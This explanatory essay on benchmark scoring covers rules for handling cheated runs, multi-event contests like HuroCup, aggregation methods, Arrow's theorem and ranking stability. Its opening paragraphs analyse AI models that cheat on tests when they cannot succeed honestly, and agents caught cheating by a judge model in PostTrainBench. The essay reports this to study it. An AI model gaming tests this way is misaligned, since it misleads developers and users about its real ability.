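Let *c* be the share of runs in which the model cheated, *s* its success rate on the other runs, and *h* the success rate it would have had on the cheated runs without cheating. Counting the cheated runs as failures makes the score too low by *ch*. Discarding them makes it too high by *c*(*s* − *h*), or too low if *h* is larger than *s*. Counting them as successes makes it too high by *c*(1 − *h*).

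Discarding runs in which the model cheated therefore works well only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. It works very badly if the model cheats only as a last resort. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 30 percent of runs and cheats whenever it fails. A tester who discards the runs with cheating is left only with successes and reports 100 percent, while a tester who counts them as failures reports the correct 30 percent.

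Counting cheating as failure is also the only one of these rules that gives a developer a reason to prevent it. But the score then mixes ability with the tendency to cheat, so a capable model can look weak. METR believes that the wording of the instructions influences how often models cheat, so changing the wording could also alter the score. A false alarm turns a legitimate success into a failure, while undetected cheating still counts as a success.

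PostTrainBench uses a milder rule. If a language model acting as judge detects cheating, the run gets the score of the untrained base model. An agent that gets caught gets the same score as one that did nothing, and a better score than one whose honest training made the model worse. Some agents did average slightly below the base models, so they would have lost little by getting caught. A score of zero would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also penalize wrongly flagged runs more heavily.

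Repairing the test and running it again can measure the ability directly, because the shortcut is gone. This takes more work, especially since the other models have to take the repaired test too. The tester also has to repeat the runs in which the model didn't cheat. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 30 percent of the time and cheats whenever it fails. If the tester reruns only the attempts in which it cheated, the model gets a second chance after every failure, and its score rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51 percent.

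## Using several scores instead of one

Closing shortcuts one at a time is slow, so some designers try to make them not worth the effort. HuroCup, a contest for humanoid robots that began in 2002, requires the same robot to compete in several events and adds up its scores. The organisers had first planned a soccer tournament, but teams quickly developed efficient walks and kicks for the flat wooden field. The remaining problems, such as working out where the robot was, were much the same for robots on wheels.

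By 2009 HuroCup had eight events: a sprint, an obstacle run, penalty kicks, carrying weights over uneven ground, weight lifting, basketball, a climbing wall and a marathon of 42.195 metres on one set of batteries. A special motor for throwing balls would help only in basketball, and its weight would make the robot slower and less stable in the other events.

The 100-hour example shows why this can work. There, an hour of work on the ability added 0.1 points and an hour on the trick added 0.4. Suppose a contest has eight events, and the ability helps in all of them but the trick helps in only one. An hour on the ability now adds 0.8 points to the total, twice as much as an hour on the trick, so the team ignores the trick. If the ability helped in fewer than four events, an hour on the trick would add more. A trick that helped in all eight events would again add four times as much per hour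 as the ability.

Anderson and colleagues, who help to run HuroCup, report that teams rarely tried throwing motors, whereas robot soccer teams built special kicking and dribbling devices. But in 2004 about half the teams used infra-red distance sensors in the obstacle run. A small sensor probably does little to hurt a robot's performance in the other events, so having many events was not enough to discourage teams from using one. The organisers added holes and gates that the sensors could not easily detect, and fewer teams used the sensors. When the rules banned them in 2009, few teams complained, presumably because few still depended on them.

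This is encouraging, but it is the organisers' own account, and they don't compare HuroCup with a similar single-event contest. Teams may also have had other reasons to avoid throwing motors, such as cost.

### Four ways to report several results

Ranking robots by their HuroCup total gives the same order as ranking them by their average score. A designer can also publish the scores separately, count how often each system beats the others, or set minimum standards and rank the systems that meet them.

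| Method | What it discourages | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: publish every score separately | Hiding a weakness behind a strength | Advertising only the best scores |
| Average: add the scores and divide by their number | Tricks that help on only one task | Collecting easy points on the tasks where scores vary most |
| Mean win rate: average the share of rivals beaten on each task | Piling up an enormous score on one task | Tiny leads that count as full wins, and entering models that favour one side |
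| Minimum standards, then a ranking on one measure | Gaining on the ranked measure by failing on another | Barely meeting the standards, and shortcuts on the ranked measure |

An average can depend on very few of its tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Atari video games, where researchers often divide a program's score by a human's. On a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude higher than people, and these games dominate the mean. Researchers have therefore moved towards the median, but a program can then get much worse at its weakest games without changing its median. An average also counts some abilities twice if tasks overlap. Two of the 19 tasks in VTAB, a set of vision tests, use the same pictures.

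Minimum standards suit measures on which a system only has to be good enough. In the MLCommons example from the first section, a contest ranks hardware by speed, counting only systems that reach a minimum accuracy. The minimum prevents fast but inaccurate systems from winning, but the contest doesn't reward accuracy beyond it.

Luck also matters when a system's true accuracy is close to the standard. If the standard is 90 percent on 1,000 items, a system with a true accuracy of 89.5 percent will pass about a third of the time. If a developer submits five such systems whose results vary independently, at least one will pass about 85 percent of the time. The designer can prevent most of these lucky passes by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above the standard.

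### How a third model can change the winner

A less obvious problem with mean win rate is that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three of a benchmark's five tasks and loses to it on the other two, so A leads by 60 percent to 40. A weaker model, C, is then added, and it finishes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two. A's mean win rate stays at 60 percent but B's rises to 70, so B now leads even though neither model's results have changed.

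| Model | Place on tasks 1–3 | Place on tasks 4–5 | Win rate before C | Win rate after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 40% | 70% |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others on three of the five tasks, so it wins 6 of its 10 comparisons. B beats A on two tasks and C on all five, so it wins 7 of 10. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is worse than both.

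C's results are arguably relevant, because A may be very bad at the last two tasks if even a weak model beats it there. But this evidence depends on which weak models happen to enter. A model that finished between A and B on the first three tasks and last on the other two would have raised A to 80 percent and left B at 40. B's developer therefore has a reason to enter a model like C, and A's developer to enter the other kind.

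### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule has to give up something of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

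- It gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever order each task puts the models in.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any other model.

Mean win rate breaks the last condition. A designer could instead compare the models two at a time and count the one that does better on most tasks as the winner. In the example, A beats both B and C by three tasks to two, so it stays in first place whether or not C is included. But majorities can form a cycle, where one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, and then there is no consistent ranking.

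In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such cycles in results for the multiple-choice test MMLU. They treated accuracy, speed and brevity of answers as three voters. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found cycles in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. When they averaged the models' ranks instead, which gives the same order as mean win rate, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

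The theorem proves only that some combinations of results must cause trouble, not that they are common. Gordienko and colleagues also tested many smaller groups of models with different sets of measures. Majority voting among the measures gave a consistent ranking in 94 percent of these cases, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. They could still find a cycle in most subjects because one inconsistent case was enough. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and 81 percent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

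They recommend checking for a consistent majority ranking and publishing it if there is one. If there isn't, a single model may still beat every other. If none does, the designer can publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Users can then choose from this shortlist by whatever matters most to them, such as accuracy. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. All but one of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

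### More varied tasks, less stable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average depends on the size of each lead. The designer then has to decide whether a 10-point lead on one task is worth as much as a 10-point lead on another.

Suppose model A scores 90 on the first task and 40 on the second, while model B scores 80 and 52. B leads on average by 66 to 65. Now suppose the second task has four options per question, and someone replaces half of its answer key with random answers. Every model gets about 25 percent on those questions, so A's score on the task falls to 32.5 and B's to 38.5. B is still ahead on that task, but A now leads on average by 61.25 to 59.25.

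Zhang and Hardt use changes like this to measure how stable a benchmark's ranking is. For benchmarks that average scores, they search for the mixture of random answers across the tasks that changes the ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, they start with the top fifth of the models and search for the weaker models that change the order of that top fifth most when added. They call the size of the change the benchmark's sensitivity, and measure it by the share of model pairs that change order and by the furthest any model moves. They also measure diversity, which is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

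Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by the number of reordered pairs, and 0.77 when it was measured by the furthest any model moved in the ranking. Across eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Missing results, which the researchers had to estimate, may have weakened these correlations.

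Benchmarks that average scores vary in their diversity and in how many pairs of models could change order. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12 percent of its model pairs could change order. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54 percent of its pairs could change order. The leaderboard's looser entry rules may also have contributed by letting in more erratic models.

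These figures describe the worst case. The search could replace up to 99 percent of a task's answers, which almost removes the task from the average. Ordinary labelling errors would have a much smaller effect. When at least half of the answers on each task had to stay correct, 13 percent of the Open LLM Leaderboard's pairs could still change order. The results for win rates also cover few models. For one image-generation benchmark, the furthest move was half the length of the ranking, but the ranking included only a fifth of the benchmark's 26 models, or about five, so the move was two places.

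A designer can run the same checks with *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. If the top of the ranking is unstable, users would learn more if the designer published the separate scores than if the designer made the tasks more alike.

### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks can also decide which model ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues averaged the scores of about 55 models over different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

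Many of the 55 models were variants of one design, so some of the changes were probably noise. But a similar pattern appeared on Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs. The overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks for which the paper lists separate results. It came first in two of four further rankings, each of which left out one of those tasks.

A model that does fairly well on everything may be more useful than a specialist, which can be a good reason to use an average. Dehghani and colleagues argue that many users need only one of the tasks, and that a single bad result can put a model behind its rivals overall. The tasks also favour certain designs. Seven of the eight tasks that Dehghani and colleagues describe in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a system to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits one class of neural network.

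The paper dates from 2021, when most of these models had to be trained separately for each task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) later analysed 16 systems on a large collection of agent benchmarks and found that those that did well on one benchmark did tend to do well on others. A single score, the weighted combination that best captures the differences between systems, accounted for 67.1 percent of the variation in benchmark results but only 32.0 percent of the variation in results on individual tasks.

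A single score can therefore roughly show which agents are stronger overall, but it predicts poorly which ones will succeed at a particular task. Some of the drop from 67 to 32 percent is probably noise, because luck averages out over a whole benchmark but not on a single task.

How much leaving out tasks changes the ranking of systems also depends on the benchmark. A few tasks chosen with hindsight reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly on WideSearch, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but less closely on CyberGym, where the correlation was 0.75.

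### What a field may lose by using one selection rule

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) don't want to abolish benchmarks, but they argue in *Position* that when conferences, funders and employers all judge work by benchmark results, ideas that don't yet raise scores may disappear before anyone finds a use for them.

They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Some jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. Their main examples from computing are graphics chips and backpropagation. Companies developed graphics chips to draw images, and the chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. Backpropagation is the standard method for training those networks, but the mathematics behind it appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors that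 did not mention neural networks. Nobody could have designed a benchmark to find this mathematics, because nobody knew the field would need it.

Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax" and describe three ways benchmarks cause it. Expensive tests favour researchers with large computing budgets. Those researchers then choose problems on which scores can rise steadily. A new approach also has to compete immediately with methods that others have tuned for years.

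They expect the loss to be greatest in research on whether AI systems are safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. A benchmark for recognising birds can rely on facts about which pictures contain birds, but people still disagree about what alignment means. If the field adopts one test too early, researchers may become very good at building systems that pass it without learning whether it measures the right thing.

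Their remedies apply mainly to institutions. A conference could run two rankings of submitted papers, one that favours novelty and one that favours benchmark results, and accept the top papers from each. It could choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit. Funders could support unusual work for a limited time and later review the results. Adding more scores to a leaderboard wouldn't be enough, because a benchmark with twenty scores is still one selection rule if every conference demands a good result on it.

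The weakness of the argument is that nobody can observe the ideas that disappeared. Its examples all succeeded in the end, and neural networks returned to favour because of their results on a benchmark, ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't identify specific ideas that were lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. They also cite a 2020 study that found the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, but they acknowledge that computing costs and the success of certain methods may have contributed.

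The argument for variety has stronger theoretical support in a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In the model, closely connected groups of scientists agree sooner, but loosely connected groups are more likely to reach the right answer. This suggests that some variety is worth keeping even if it delays agreement. The model doesn't show how much variety to keep, or that benchmarks have reduced it too far.

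### The case for one number

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been very effective at coordinating research. A shared score lets people who have never met build on each other's work without agreeing on a theory. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt gives the example of CIFAR-10, which appeared in more than 15,000 papers. Researchers could try a new network on its small images with little computation, then test the promising ones on ImageNet. ImageNet's rankings are stable across datasets, which suggests that this shared effort produced real improvements.

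A single number is also hard to reinterpret afterwards. When a benchmark reports speed, accuracy and cost separately, a developer whose system comes last on accuracy can decide after seeing the results that speed matters more. If everyone agreed beforehand to rank by accuracy, the system ranks last regardless of its speed.

A single score also leaves less room for selective reporting. Suppose two systems are equally good. On one measure, the newer system has about a 2 percent chance of leading by more than two standard errors through luck. If its developer can choose from 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one shows such a lead is about 37 percent. Dehghani and colleagues call this danger "rigging the lottery". They describe it in research on recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers have more freedom to choose their own tasks and can pick tests that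 suit their method, even without meaning to. They criticize the single aggregated score but also want clearer common guidelines, because when there is no agreed test, results can depend on which tests researchers happen to choose.

This protection weakens when there are many benchmarks, because a developer who can't choose among the scores within one benchmark can still choose which benchmarks to mention.

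A designer can publish several scores and still keep much of the protection a single score gives by announcing the tasks, weights and any minimum standards before anyone has results, and by requiring every entrant to publish all of its scores. An entrant can still argue for different weights, but readers will know that it did so after the results were in.
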